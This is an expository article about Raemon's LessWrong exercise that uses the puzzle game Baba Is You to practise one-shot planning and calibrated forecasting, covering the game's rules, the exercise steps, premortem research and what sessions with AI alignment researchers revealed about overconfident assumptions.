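# Raemon's "Baba Is You" exercise in making plans and anticipating surprises

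## Why the exercise was made, and why it uses this game

In February 2024 Raemon, a programmer and writer who works on the internet forum LessWrong, published a two-to-three-hour planning exercise that uses Baba Is You, a puzzle video game from 2019. The player studies a level without moving anything, writes out a complete plan for solving it, estimates how likely each step is to go as expected, and only then begins to play. Raemon meant it as practice for problems where trial and error works badly, especially AI alignment, the attempt to make sure that AI systems, including ones far more capable than today's, do what people want.

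LessWrong is a community blog and forum about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2009, and it became a major online hub for "rationalists", people who use deliberate methods to improve their thinking. "Raemon" is the username of Raymond Arnold, whom LessWrong lists as a member of its core team who has organized in the community since 2011. LessWrong's index page *Exercises / Problem-Sets* dates his post about the exercise to 24 February 2024. By then he had tried the exercise on about six people, including himself, and he still called it experimental.

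### Problems with poor feedback

For most complex problems, people do well to rely on a feedback loop, in which they act, see the result and correct their next action. Raemon writes in *Exercise: Planmaking, Surprise Anticipation, and “Baba is You”* (2024) that a person can think for a very long time and then find out from five minutes' contact with reality that all that thinking was in the wrong direction. His exercise is for the exceptions, when an experiment takes too long, its results are too noisy to read, or a plan has to work on the first attempt.

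A commenter on Raemon's earlier post, *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), rated feedback loops by speed, noise and richness. An archer sees within a second or two where the arrow landed. A high-frequency trader also gets results quickly, but chance affects them so much that the signal is hard to find. Someone writing to strangers on a dating site learns very little from each message, only whether the other person replied and what they said. Forecasting is slow and also yields little information per forecast. As a partial remedy, the commenter suggested that forecasters write down their reasoning with each forecast, so that they can use the eventual result to assess the whole chain of thought. Raemon's exercise uses much the same method, since the player gives each step of the plan its own probability and can see afterwards which step failed.

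When no feedback arrives until the end, the only option is one-shot planning, which means making a complete plan that has to work the first time, without experiments along the way. Small doubts about each step add up quickly. If ten steps must all succeed, and each independently has a 90% chance, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A planner who is 90% sure of every step should therefore expect the plan to fail, and would need to be about 99% sure of each step to reach 90% overall.

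Raemon's remedy starts with a quick question, "How do I expect this plan to turn out?" He thinks that asking it is often enough to bring the likely failures to mind, and that fixing them on paper is often faster than carrying out the plan, seeing it fail and starting over. Answering the question uses what he calls the "inner sim" (inner simulator), the intuitive sense of how an imagined course of events would turn out. For example, someone who pictures a full glass balanced on the arm of a sofa expects a spill without calculating anything. Murphyjitsu, a technique from the Center for Applied Rationality (a Berkeley nonprofit that taught reasoning skills in workshops), applies the same sense to plans. The planner imagines that the plan has failed, asks why, fixes it, and repeats this until failure would be surprising. Raemon describes his exercise as similar to Murphyjitsu, with a somewhat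 different flavor.

Raemon's players also write down probabilities, which lets them check their calibration, or how well their stated probabilities match the results. About 70% of the things that a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely happen. Someone who keeps saying 70% but is right one time in five also has an inner simulator, but should trust its predictions less. Measuring calibration well takes many predictions. One level of a puzzle game provides perhaps a handful, enough to reveal gross overconfidence but little else. Raemon lists calibration and the inner simulator among the skills that the exercise trains, along with planmaking and patience.

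### What Raemon wanted it for

Raemon thinks alignment has some of the worst feedback of any field. The systems that worry him most do not exist yet. Researchers disagree about whether there will be a second try, and about how much they can learn about those systems from experiments on current models. In *Exercise*, he also worries about newcomers to the field, many of whom, he writes, do not feel they can make progress on the more theoretical questions. They end up in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, or in evaluations ("evals"), tests of what a model can do and tends to do. That work at least gives them a feedback loop.

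He offers this as an impression, without figures on how newcomers choose their subjects. He worries that people may choose a direction because it produces results, whether or not those results bear on the problem they came to solve. He does not argue that interpretability and evaluations are useless. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (2024) later gave part of the reasoning. It is unclear whether lessons from current machine learning apply to superintelligent agents, and many of the tempting feedback loops also lead researchers to make AI more capable. He thought that theorists had just as much reason to be scared, because their feedback is weak or missing.

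The exercise was meant to provide some building blocks for thinking in that situation, where researchers have to get what little information they can from a terrible feedback loop. Raemon said in the post that he did not know whether the skill would transfer, meaning whether practicing it in the exercise would improve performance in the domains he cared about.

The exercise is part of a larger project that Raemon calls feedbackloop-first rationality. He began it in 2023 with the claim that hard things are hard because they have bad feedback loops, and predicted that people can learn to think better even about such things if they invent better loops and practice. He started with *Thinking Physics*, a collection of puzzles that require little formal physics or mathematics. He aimed for 95% confidence in each answer, and checked whether he was getting better at the puzzles and at his job. In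 November 2023 he set up a practice club, and wrote in *Raemon's Deliberate (“Purposeful?”) Practice Club* that a person should be able to tell whether the training is helping. Early in 2024 he spent six weeks on a training program, which he described in *Rationality Research Report* (2024), posted on the same day as the exercise. He planned to alternate puzzles of about three hours, each with a clear right answer, with longer sessions on people's real problems, and to take the puzzles from domains as different from each other as possible. One of the puzzles came from Baba Is You. He tried it in individual sessions with three scholars from MATS, a program that matches junior alignment researchers with mentors. The game was also among the first-day exercises in his *“Fractal Strategy” workshop report* of April 2024. He posted a related worksheet, "Think it Faster", in February 2025.

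One reader of *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* objected that feedback loops work well in engineering, where people have an end product in mind and can adjust their work towards it, but that people in an early-stage science often do not know what they are aiming at. For that reason, the reader thought that putting feedback first could do active harm in alignment. The objection partly applies to the puzzle exercise too. A player knows that the level has a solution and can usually work out what counts as winning, so the exercise mostly gives practice in finding a way to reach a goal, and very little in choosing one.

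### How Baba Is You works

The Finnish developer Arvi Teikari, who works under the name Hempuli, made the first version of Baba Is You as a short demo for a game-making event in 2017 and released the full game in March 2019. Each level is a grid that fits on one screen. It contains simple pictures of objects, such as walls, rocks, water and a flag, and tiles with words on them. The words form short sentences, usually a noun, the word IS and a property. These sentences are the rules of the level, and each rule applies only while its tiles are next to each other in a line, across or down.

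Take a level with three sentences:

- BABA IS YOU: the player controls Baba, a small white creature.
- WALL IS STOP: nothing can walk through a wall.
- FLAG IS WIN: the player wins by moving Baba onto the flag.

A fourth common property is PUSH. If ROCK IS PUSH is on the screen, Baba can push rocks, and without that sentence Baba walks over them. Objects have no properties of their own, so even a wall isn't solid until a sentence makes it so. Teikari at first planned to give objects some properties, so that ice would melt near lava unless a sentence prevented it, but decided that the game would be more interesting without any.

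Baba can push the word tiles too, and most of the game follows from this. If a wall separates Baba from the flag, the player can push STOP out of WALL IS STOP so that Baba can walk through the wall. A stranger solution is to push WALL out of that rule and into FLAG's place in FLAG IS WIN. Walls then stop being solid, and WALL IS WIN makes every wall a goal, so Baba wins by stepping onto the nearest one. Replacing BABA with ROCK in BABA IS YOU would give the player control of all the rocks. Breaking BABA IS YOU without replacing it usually leaves the player in control of nothing, and they must undo the move or restart.

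Nouns can also follow IS. ROCK IS FLAG turns every rock into a flag at once. The level designer places some sentences in corners that Baba cannot reach, to keep a rule in place for the whole level.

### Why the game suits the exercise

Baba Is You normally gives players excellent feedback, since they see the effect of each move immediately and can undo it freely. In Raemon's exercise, players get no feedback from the game until their plan is ready. They practice working without feedback but still find out the same afternoon how good the plan was, whereas someone who plans a five-year research program may wait five years to find out.

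Many puzzle games would allow this much, but Baba Is You differs in the kind of uncertainty it contains. A commenter under Raemon's post explained the difference with a scale running from logic to exploration. Puzzles like sudoku are at the logic end. The solver has all the necessary information from the start and can verify the answer without help. The only uncertainty is logical, meaning that the solver has not yet worked out what follows from the facts. Twenty questions is at the exploration end. One player has to draw out information that the other withholds, and knowing all of it would be the same as having the solution. This uncertainty is about the environment, and thought alone cannot remove it.

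Baba Is You is close to the logic end, but not at it. Players can see the whole level, and most of the difficulty is in working out consequences. A planner who knows every word on the screen may still forget that WALL IS WIN is useless while a second WALL IS STOP keeps Baba from stepping onto a wall. But the game also keeps introducing new words, and players normally learn what these do by trying them. A newcomer who reads WATER IS SINK may guess that water destroys whatever enters it, but not that the water on that square disappears too.

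The exercise needs both kinds of difficulty. In sudoku, a careful solver can be certain of every step before writing a digit, so only a mistake could lead to a surprise, and the solver would have little to estimate. Twenty questions requires hardly any planning beyond a policy for asking questions. The commenter thought that the usable part of the scale was quite narrow and that Baba Is You happened to lie in it. The game's exact position depends on the player, though. Somebody who remembers how every word behaves is doing something much closer to sudoku. This is presumably why Raemon prefers players who have never seen the game, and advises the others to pick a level with at least one mechanic that is new to them.

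Six months later Raemon was still impressed by this analysis, and he added a point he had heard from someone else. In many puzzle games the player feels completely stuck until the solution is suddenly obvious, but Baba Is You has an unusual number of levels where the player sees a few plausible solutions early on that all turn out to be dead ends. He described this from his own play in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*. Some parts of a level are easy to move into useful-looking positions, and moving them opens up new options, but not the ones needed to win. He considers such levels valuable for training research taste, the sense of which lines of work will be productive. He was unsure whether the game has so many of them because of its mechanics or because of the level designer's skill. Teikari's account of his method gives some support to the second explanation, since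 he often thought of an amusing solution first and then built a level around it.

The harder levels are difficult to plan for another reason. One commenter observed that in most puzzle games, a player who knows the start and the end can infer a single missing step, because it has to connect with both. Many levels of Baba Is You have two missing steps in the middle. The player does not know what the level should look like between them, so each step has only one known end, and there are far more possibilities to search.

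Other games came up in the discussion. The Witness, a game of line-drawing puzzles, is nearer the exploration end. Each series of puzzles depends on a hidden rule that the player has to infer by experiment, and most of the puzzles are easy once the player knows it. A plan written before the first move would be little more than a guess at the rule. The Talos Principle is closer to Baba Is You, because it has few rules and players have to use them inventively. However, players cannot always see a whole puzzle before they start, and the functions of its devices seem harder for a newcomer to guess than that of a tile that reads STOP.

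Patrick's Parabox is a box-pushing game similar to Baba Is You. The commenter who proposed the scale found its puzzles ordinary and quit out of boredom. Raemon built a separate exercise on the game's opening but concluded that the rest did not suit his purposes. Another reader suggested Outer Wilds, in which the player explores a small solar system. Raemon thought he would need a new exercise for it, because his existing one works best when puzzles come in fairly discrete chunks and the player can see most of a puzzle at once.

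## How the exercise works, step by step

The instructions in *Exercise* begin with choosing a level and end with a written review. Raemon advises reading all the steps first. For groups, he suggests an organizer who has done the exercise once and can help people who get stuck.

### Choosing a level

Players need a level they have not solved, hard enough that their first idea will probably fail but not so hard that they never find a promising one. Raemon found suitable levels by trial and error. At first, newcomers began at the start of the game and everyone else continued from wherever they had stopped, but neither arrangement worked well. The first few levels left newcomers too little to plan, because they are tutorials that more or less force the player to discover the rules. For people who had played before, the next level in an old saved game was likely to be unusually hard, because players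 tend to give up at a puzzle they can't solve. At the April 2024 workshop, one participant worked on an abandoned level for two hours, looked up the solution, and decided that they would never have found it. That participant was the only one at the workshop who gave the exercise a poor rating.

Raemon then built an opening level for people who have never played (code K9RG-G8K2) and revised it after a couple of playtests. For people with some experience, he picked two levels from partway through the game that he thought worked particularly well, "Tiny Pond" (44YI-7VH7) and "The River" (98x8-I1IC). Anyone who has already solved those has to judge the difficulty of the remaining levels themselves, which is hard without starting to solve them. People who have finished the game can look through levels that other players have made.

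Newcomers get the fullest version of the exercise, because they also have to work out the rules and what counts as winning. Raemon asks them not to read about the game beforehand and to skip its opening animation, which reveals a little about the game.

### Observing and guessing

The player first studies the screen and writes down every detail that seems relevant. Raemon also recommends "livelogging", which means noting thoughts as they occur. The player can check these notes during the review, when it is easy to misremember a confused half hour as steady progress. In *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop*, a participant in one of his workshops describes live logging as a way to make one's thinking visible to oneself. While practicing on Baba Is You, Raemon developed a shorthand for his notes, which he explains in *Fluent, Cruxy Predictions* (2024). He writes PROMISING whenever an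 idea feels really compelling. A player who does the same can later count how many of those ideas proved useful.

Some people told Raemon that his note-based way of working felt rigid. He accepted that writing is not always the right approach, but thought that some of them would benefit from learning it, because a document holds more than a person can keep in mind at once.

The player then guesses how each unfamiliar element will behave. Even a newcomer has some evidence, from other games and from the ordinary meanings of the words. Players should consider several possibilities for each unknown rule. The usual mistake is to make one reasonable guess and then plan as though it were a fact. A later version of Raemon's worksheet is meant to prevent this by requiring players to spend ten minutes on observations and predictions before they plan anything. They also write at least two hypotheses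 for each uncertainty and give each hypothesis a probability.

### Writing the plan, and what to do when stuck

The player writes the plan as a series of steps. It can branch, with plan A for one result of a move and plan B for another. Raemon advises against following every branch, since the most likely one and one or two backups are enough.

Backups also make the forecasts more useful, because a forecast can only change a decision if there is another plan to switch to. In *Fluent, Cruxy Predictions*, Raemon describes people who have only one idea, predict that it will go "pretty well", and go ahead because they have nothing to compare it with. Plans also go wrong when they are vague. "Get past the water" names a result but not the moves that would produce it, so the player cannot sensibly estimate whether it will work.

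A player with no idea what to do sets a timer for ten minutes and tries to list at least ten metastrategies, which are ways of finding a strategy. Raemon calls this metastrategic brainstorming. In his example from war, a surprise cavalry attack is a strategy, while asking an advisor or inventing a tabletop war game is a metastrategy. In Baba Is You, "move the rock first" would be a strategy, and "list every sentence that these tiles could form" would be a metastrategy. Players should write down only metastrategies while the timer runs, since people who go back to the puzzle itself tend to return to the same failed approach.

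Raemon's examples include dividing the problem into subgoals, listing as many dumb ideas as possible, and getting a snack. He encourages people to mix conceptual, physical and social approaches, although asking a friend for help may defeat the purpose during training. When ideas run out, he recommends lowering one's standards and writing down bad ideas, which often lead to better ones. He keeps his list of examples short because he wants people to learn to produce strategies when none of the familiar ones fit. After the brainstorm, he suggests trying about three approaches a little way before committing to one. According to *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop*, he considers this ability 40–60% of the skill of making better plans.

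A reader objected that brainstorming is only one method, and that a walk or a conversation sometimes works better. Raemon agreed and said he might add a caveat. The timed list still interrupts someone who has spent twenty minutes on the same dead end, but it achieves little if the player writes ten strategies and tries none of them.

### Predicting surprises

After writing down the plan, the player records how likely each step is to go as expected, considering what might happen instead. Sometimes an alternative seems more likely than the planned outcome. The player then revises the plan and its probabilities, and finally estimates the chance that the whole plan will work.

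This part trains the player's inner simulator and calibration. In his "Fractal Strategy" workshop report, Raemon says that most of the immediate value comes from making the question specific rather than from putting a number on it. The numbers become useful later, when the player can compare them with what happened. A player who writes 90% beside every step out of habit has skipped the thinking and will learn little from the comparison.

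### Playing, trying again and reviewing

The player now carries out the plan. If it fails, Raemon asks whether the failure was a "surprise surprise", his phrase for an outcome the player had not considered at all. A player who had given the failed step a 60% chance of working had at least found the doubtful part of the plan. A surprise surprise means the player was missing something about how the level works, and needs to look for better hypotheses as well as better probabilities.

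After a failure, the player returns to planning with another ten-minute brainstorm. Raemon asks for three serious attempts, after which he thinks it is fine to play normally. One reader suggested that the player should instead play only until new information turns up that might allow a better plan, then stop and plan again. This would give more practice at planning and is closer to how researchers use experiments, but Raemon's rule limits how long a player has to stay stuck. Under either rule, only the first attempt truly tests one-shot planning, because later plans can use information from earlier failures.

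The debrief takes another ten minutes, whether or not the player solved the level. Raemon asks players which thoughts were useful, where their thinking changed direction, how they could have reached the right idea faster, and whether the key to the solution has a more general form. On the later worksheet, players also look for clues that could have warned them of each surprise and estimate the fewest steps a more skilled version of themselves would have needed.

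In the worksheet, Raemon describes this reflection as the most important part of the exercise, but it is easy to do badly. A lesson can be too narrow to use outside the game, such as "remember what SINK does", or too general to change what anyone does next, such as "always question your assumptions". Raemon therefore asks for the broadest lesson that does not feel like overfitting, which means fitting this one case too closely or reading too much into it. One reader found the list of questions intimidating and said their first question would be whether they had just been unlucky. Raemon answered that the prompts were only suggestions.

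### What the later worksheet adds

In the original version, players may not experiment before they have a plan. The later worksheet allows experiments, but each move costs an imaginary $5,000 and takes an imaginary week of research, so walking five squares to test a guess costs $25,000 and takes more than a month. Players should solve the level in one attempt if they can, and otherwise with as few experiments as possible. This makes the game more like expensive research, where a test has to be worth the money and time.

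The worksheet also sets a target of 95% confidence in the plan. Players may go ahead with less, and Raemon prefers an honest low number to an inflated one. The target is demanding because a plan with four independent steps reaches 95% only if each step has a nearly 99% chance of working.

Just before playing, the player separately estimates the probability that the plan will succeed, that a "surprise surprise" will occur, and that they will make a slip in carrying out the plan. Raemon had already used the last two as standard questions about his own plans, and the workshop report lists them. Making separate forecasts makes it easier to tell whether a player who fails needs a better theory of the level or needs to take more care, for example because they understood the level but pushed a tile one square too far. The three probabilities need not add up to 100%, since a plan can succeed despite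 a surprise.

### An invented example

In an invented level, Baba starts in a small walled room with a rock and the sentence WALL IS STOP. Outside the room, a line of water one square wide runs from the top of the screen to the bottom, with the flag on the far side. The sentence WATER IS SINK stands on open floor between the room and the water. BABA IS YOU, ROCK IS PUSH and FLAG IS WIN are in corners where Baba cannot move them. The player knows every word except SINK.

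The player writes down three guesses about SINK:

- Water destroys whatever enters it, and the water stays (40%).
- Water and whatever enters it disappear together (35%).
- Whatever enters the water settles on the bottom and fills the square, so that Baba can walk over it (25%).

Pushing the rock into the water would open a way across under the second and third guesses, which together have a probability of 60%. The first plan therefore looks like this:

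| Step | Chance | What might happen instead |
|---|---|---|
| Push STOP out of WALL IS STOP | 95% | The tile jams against something |
| Push the rock out of the room to the water's edge | 95% | The rock gets stuck along the way |
| Push the rock into the water and cross there | 60% | The rock disappears and the water stays |
| Walk onto the flag | 95% | The player has misunderstood how to win |

If the steps are independent, the plan works with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.95, or about 51%. If they aren't independent, the multiplication is still correct as long as each figure is the chance that a step works given that all the earlier ones have worked, which is the natural way to estimate a sequence. If the player instead estimated each step without considering the others, the four figures still limit the answer. The whole plan cannot be more likely to work than its weakest step, at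 60%, so an overall estimate of 80% would be inconsistent with these figures. The probability also cannot be lower than 45%, because the chances of failure add up to 55%.

The player can also use the figures to see where more thought would help. Making the first step certain would raise the total only from 51% to 54%, while raising the third step to 95% would bring it to 81%. So the player should stop refining the route out of the room and look for a way across the water that does not depend on knowing what SINK means. Once the walls stop being solid, the player can reach WATER IS SINK. If breaking WALL IS STOP makes walls harmless, pushing SINK out of its sentence should do the same for water and let the player walk across. If the player gives this new third step 90% and leaves the other figures unchanged, the total rises to about 77%.

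The rock can stay in the plan as a backup in case the SINK tile turns out to be stuck, but it won't help if Baba walks into water that is still dangerous and disappears.

In the real game the second guess about SINK is correct, so the original plan would have worked too. Its success would not show that 60% was too low, since things with a 60% chance happen more often than not. A plan of ten steps at 90% each has about a 35% chance of working, but no single weak step to fix. Making any one step certain raises the total only to 39%, so the planner would do better to look for a shorter plan, or for one uncertain belief that many of the steps depend on.

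### Murphyjitsu and the premortem

Murphyjitsu tests the plan as a whole. According to the Center for Applied Rationality's *Murphyjitsu*, the planner makes a plan concrete enough to picture, then imagines it failing and adds one new safeguard. The planner repeats the last two steps until failure would be a complete shock.

The method is meant to correct people's bias toward optimistic plans, which pessimism alone does not seem to remove. The instructions cite an experiment in which 37 psychology students estimated how long they would take to finish their theses if everything went as badly as possible. Their average estimate was 48.6 days, but they actually took 55.5 days on average.

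In *Fluent, Cruxy Predictions*, Raemon presents explicit predictions as an addition to Murphyjitsu that trains the planner's sense of surprise. Using probabilities also avoids a problem with Murphyjitsu's stopping rule, which is to keep repairing a plan until its failure would be shocking. One LessWrong user, in a comment that begins *I have the suspicion that everyone is secretly a master at Inner Sim*, reported never reaching that point because running out of energy or becoming too anxious was always a believable way to fail. The user settled for making plans as close to failproof as they could. A planner who uses probabilities can explicitly settle for 80% when further repairs aren't worth making.

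Both methods depend on the inner simulator, which is reliable only where a person has relevant experience. According to the Murphyjitsu instructions, it often gives confident answers elsewhere too. For example, many drivers brake hard the first time they skid on ice, because braking has always stopped the car before. A newcomer's first guess about SINK may be no better informed. The same instructions describe Murphyjitsu as having strong anecdotal support but no formal research behind it.

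Researchers have studied a similar exercise, the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein developed for project teams. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) describes how the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and everyone spends a few minutes independently writing down reasons. They take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete, and the project manager uses it to strengthen the plan. Klein's main purpose was to make it safe for people to express doubts. In one session, a team member who had been silent in an earlier meeting pointed out that an algorithm would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

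Someone planning a puzzle solution alone doesn't have to worry about offending colleagues, so imagining a failure is useful only if it improves their own thinking. Klein says a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that imagining an event had already happened improved people's ability to correctly identify reasons for it by 30%. Jason Collins points out in *The premortem* that this overstates the result. People produced about 30% more reasons, but the researchers did not assess their quality.

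The later evidence is clearest on confidence. Collins describes a 2010 experiment in which 178 students evaluated a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found that confidence fell more among students who imagined failure than among those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, they found no significant difference between people working alone and in groups. This is mildly encouraging for people who plan alone, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

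Lower confidence is an improvement only if the planner was overconfident. These experiments did not show whether the students' new confidence was more accurate, but a Baba Is You player can find this out about their own confidence within minutes.

There is some evidence that premortems also produce better ideas. In an experiment with 101 program managers and engineers, which Collins also reviews, teams looked for risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. An expert panel judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan, than the teams that brainstormed. Gallop's thesis, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the premortem did better in three of its hypothesis tests.

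People do not always act on the problems they foresee. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total, on basketball and fantasy football predictions, health goals and anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but participants also blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and were no more likely to act to improve their results. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams on year-long projects. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was among their main worries, but few teams simplified their games.

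A field experiment with 52 army cadets had a better result. Teams that used the premortem in timed exercises committed fewer fouls and fixated less on one approach than teams that used a standard military method, and they took no longer to plan. Raemon's exercise is less prone to the problems that Gandhi and colleagues found. The player can't blame a failed plan on outside events such as the weather, and is supposed to change the plan before moving whenever another outcome looks more likely than the expected one.

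## What happened when AI safety researchers tried it, and what that shows

In July 2024, five months after publishing the exercise, Raemon described in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* how several people had done at it. He had first run it with three junior alignment researchers, one at a time. Two were new to Baba Is You and finished the first couple of levels without much trouble before reaching a harder one. The third had played a little before and began near where he had left off.

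All three participants went wrong in the same way. Each studied the level for a while and said it looked basically impossible unless some assumption held that they did not really believe. They then gave that assumption about a 70% chance of being true and carried out a plan that relied on it. The assumption was false and the plan failed. Each then tried a different doubtful assumption, again at about 70%, and failed again. The third round went the same way, except that one participant had lowered a forecast to 60% because he had been wrong before. All nine forecasts were wrong.

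Raemon's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group of young, smart people and got similar results, including a plan that failed although someone was 90% sure it would work. Raemon doesn't say how many people took part or how many forecasts they made, so this adds little beyond showing that a second organizer saw the same pattern.

Raemon later ran the exercise with a mix of younger and more experienced people from AI safety, several of whom leaned pessimistic, and thought this group did better overall. One person wrote a correct plan on the first try. Another failed but had given the plan a suitably low chance of success. A third, whom Raemon calls Bob, expected the task to be hard but doable and made three attempts, giving each about a 50% chance. Bob had predicted being surprised, but still made errors for reasons Bob had not considered. Bob came away shaken, unsure whether to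 believe in long-term planning at all, and alarmed at how many people talk confidently about events several steps ahead.

### How much the numbers show

Bad luck is a poor explanation for the failure of all nine forecasts by the first three researchers. If the researchers had been well calibrated and their forecasts independent, each 70% forecast would have had a 30% chance of failing, and all nine would have failed with probability 0.3⁹, or about 2 in 100,000. Changing one forecast from 70% to 60% raises this only to about 2.6 in 100,000.

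The forecasts were not really independent, though, because a player who misunderstands how a level works will probably carry the same misunderstanding into the next plan. To be much more cautious, we can count each person as a single observation. The probability that three calibrated people would all fail is then 0.3³, or 2.7%, which still suggests overconfidence but is no longer overwhelming evidence of it.

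The count also leaves out the easy levels. When Raemon first wrote the post, he had forgotten that the two newcomers had solved these by the same method, and he acknowledged in the comments that this made the story less persuasive. If each newcomer had solved two levels with their first plan, the overall record would be four successes in thirteen, or 31%. That is still far below 70%, but reporting only the nine failures makes the participants look worse. Raemon said that the first levels mostly teach the mechanics and are much easier. Psychologists have found that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less so on easy ones, so a session that continues until the player gets stuck will tend to show overconfidence.

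The sessions had no control group, such as engineers or professional puzzle designers, so they cannot show that alignment researchers are worse at the exercise than other people. It is also unclear whether the later group did better because of its members' experience, their pessimism, or easier levels. Raemon did not know whether the first three participants had ever practiced calibration.

Bob's forecasts aren't evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated person who gives three independent plans a 50% chance each will see all three fail one time in eight. Bob's trouble was in listing what might go wrong. A planner can put the right probability on "something I haven't thought of" and still not know what to prepare for.

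### From "impossible unless" to "70% likely"

Raemon was most interested in hearing people make the error aloud. They said the level was impossible if their assumption was false, often added that they wouldn't normally have thought the assumption likely, and then called it 70% likely. In *Optimistic Assumptions*, he describes this as slipping sideways into a more convenient world. He suspects that 70% appealed to them because it was low enough to leave them an excuse and high enough to justify going ahead.

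Several commenters objected that this reasoning makes some sense in a puzzle game, where the player knows that the level has a solution. If there is no solution without assumption X, then X must be true. The argument is valid, and the level almost certainly does have a solution. But the participants had weak grounds for believing that there was none without X, because they had searched the possibilities much less thoroughly than they thought.

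A calculation shows how thorough the search would have to be. Suppose the player thought X was 10% likely before considering solvability, and that X would make the level solvable. Let *m* be the chance that the player has missed a solution that does not need X, independent of whether X is true. Given that the level is solvable, the probability of X is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*m*).

| Chance of a missed solution (*m*) | Probability of X, given that the level is solvable |
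|---|---|
| 5% | 69% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 11% |

So knowing that the level is solvable can justify 70% confidence in an otherwise unlikely guess, but only if the player is about 95% sure of having overlooked nothing. Few newcomers to a game with unfamiliar rules could justify being that sure. One experienced player commented that after "proving" a puzzle impossible, they usually try a lot of unlikely things, and fewer than 10% of these work. In what they called the "final" level of Baba Is You, the same player had a detailed plan, complete except for one obstacle, and spent hours trying to get past it. The eventual solution used a radically different approach that never overcame that obstacle.

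The second and third forecasts are harder to defend than the first. The participants knew the level was solvable, so when their first assumption turned out to be false, they could tell that their search had missed something. At that point *m* should have risen sharply. Instead they treated the next assumption as the only remaining possibility and gave it roughly the same probability.

One commenter proposed a better test, in which an organizer would use the game's level editor to make several levels, some of them impossible. Players would write either a solution or a proof that none exists. They would no longer have the guarantee of a solution that makes the inference tempting, so the test would show whether people still talk themselves into convenient assumptions. The commenter expected players to do even worse.

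Alignment isn't guaranteed to have a feasible solution. A researcher who finds that every plan fails unless X is true has learned that X matters, but has no new reason to believe it. If X was 10% likely before, it still is. Someone who reasons about alignment as the participants reasoned about the game both assumes that a feasible solution exists and overestimates how thoroughly they have searched for one. Raemon agreed with the commenter who made this point and said he had tried to get at it in the post.

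Planning around an unlikely assumption can be sensible. *AI Options, not 'Optimism'* considers a world that has to solve several unprecedented problems to avoid disaster, where success depends heavily on having a superintelligence that people can steer. Someone who doubts that anyone will build such a system can still reasonably ask what it would make possible. Planners go wrong when they judge the assumption more likely because it is useful. If X is 10% likely and a plan based on X works half the time when X is true, the plan has a 5% chance. A rival plan with a 20% chance is much better, but someone who has come to believe that X is 70% likely will rate the first plan at 35% and choose it. They may also accept a reckless plan that does serious harm if X is false, which is one of Yudkowsky's complaints that Raemon had in mind.

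### Whether the right answer feels different

Raemon later suggested a way for players to notice the error in *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* (September 2024). He writes that people who do not clearly understand a level tend to reason their way into accepting sketchy premises, while the true solution often feels crisp, clear and inevitable. He had noticed something similar with *Thinking Physics*, where at first he checked his answer when he felt fairly sure and could think of nothing more to do, and was wrong more often than right. Then, on one problem, he found a model so clear that any other answer would have surprised him. He still got some later problems wrong, mostly through impatience, but he could tell which parts of his understanding were vague.

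Psychological research gives this some support. In *Premonitions of Insight Predict Impending Error* (1986), Janet Metcalfe had people repeatedly rate how close they felt to solving a problem. On problems that require a sudden insight, ratings tended to stay low until just before a correct solution, while a gradual rise more often came before a wrong answer. In *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions* (2016), Carola Salvi and colleagues compared answers that people said had come to them suddenly with answers they had worked out step by step. In four experiments with different kinds of puzzles, the sudden answers were more accurate on average. The researchers suggested that an insight arrives only when the mind has finished working on the problem, whereas someone reasoning step by step can stop early and guess.

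The participants' 70% forecasts look like guesses of that kind. But these experiments used short puzzles, often with a one-word answer that a person can check against the question almost immediately. A plan for a Baba Is You level has many steps and may depend on an unknown rule, which a crisp guess doesn't confirm. The feeling is also least tested in superintelligence alignment, where Raemon would most like to use it, because researchers have no confirmed solutions to compare with the ideas that felt right. For the puzzles, he recommends checking the feeling by writing down a probability, or a sentence about any remaining doubts, before looking at the answer.

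### What the results imply about alignment

Raemon drew a warning from the sessions for people in policy as well as for theorists and machine-learning researchers. He says policy workers can partly see some levers of power, but not how these fit together or whether they connect to long-term safety. He also does not accept a record of running experiments on current models or producing interesting theory as proof of good judgment. He writes "I think we are guessing" about what good research taste for preventing an AI catastrophe would be.

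Raemon admits that "be scared" is not very useful advice and that he has no great prescription. He is more hopeful about researchers who list their foundational assumptions and ask what they would do if these were wrong, and about those who learn from mentors with different viewpoints. He also looks for people who have thought through everything that has to go right before their research could prevent a catastrophe.

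He thinks puzzles are mostly easier than research projects, which would make failure at them more worrying. He says a puzzle is designed to be solvable and presents a small world with a fairly clear question, and the player finds out at the end whether the answer was right. But puzzles are also designed to be counterintuitive, which makes them unfairly hard.

One commenter thought the same anecdotes could support the opposite conclusion, because if people reason badly about unfamiliar subjects, that is a reason to distrust arguments that AI will bring doom as well as plans for alignment. Another reader replied that the participants had repeatedly made optimistic assumptions because a plan needed them. An error that consistently favors plans calls for a higher standard of evidence for plans in particular, not just more uncertainty about everything.

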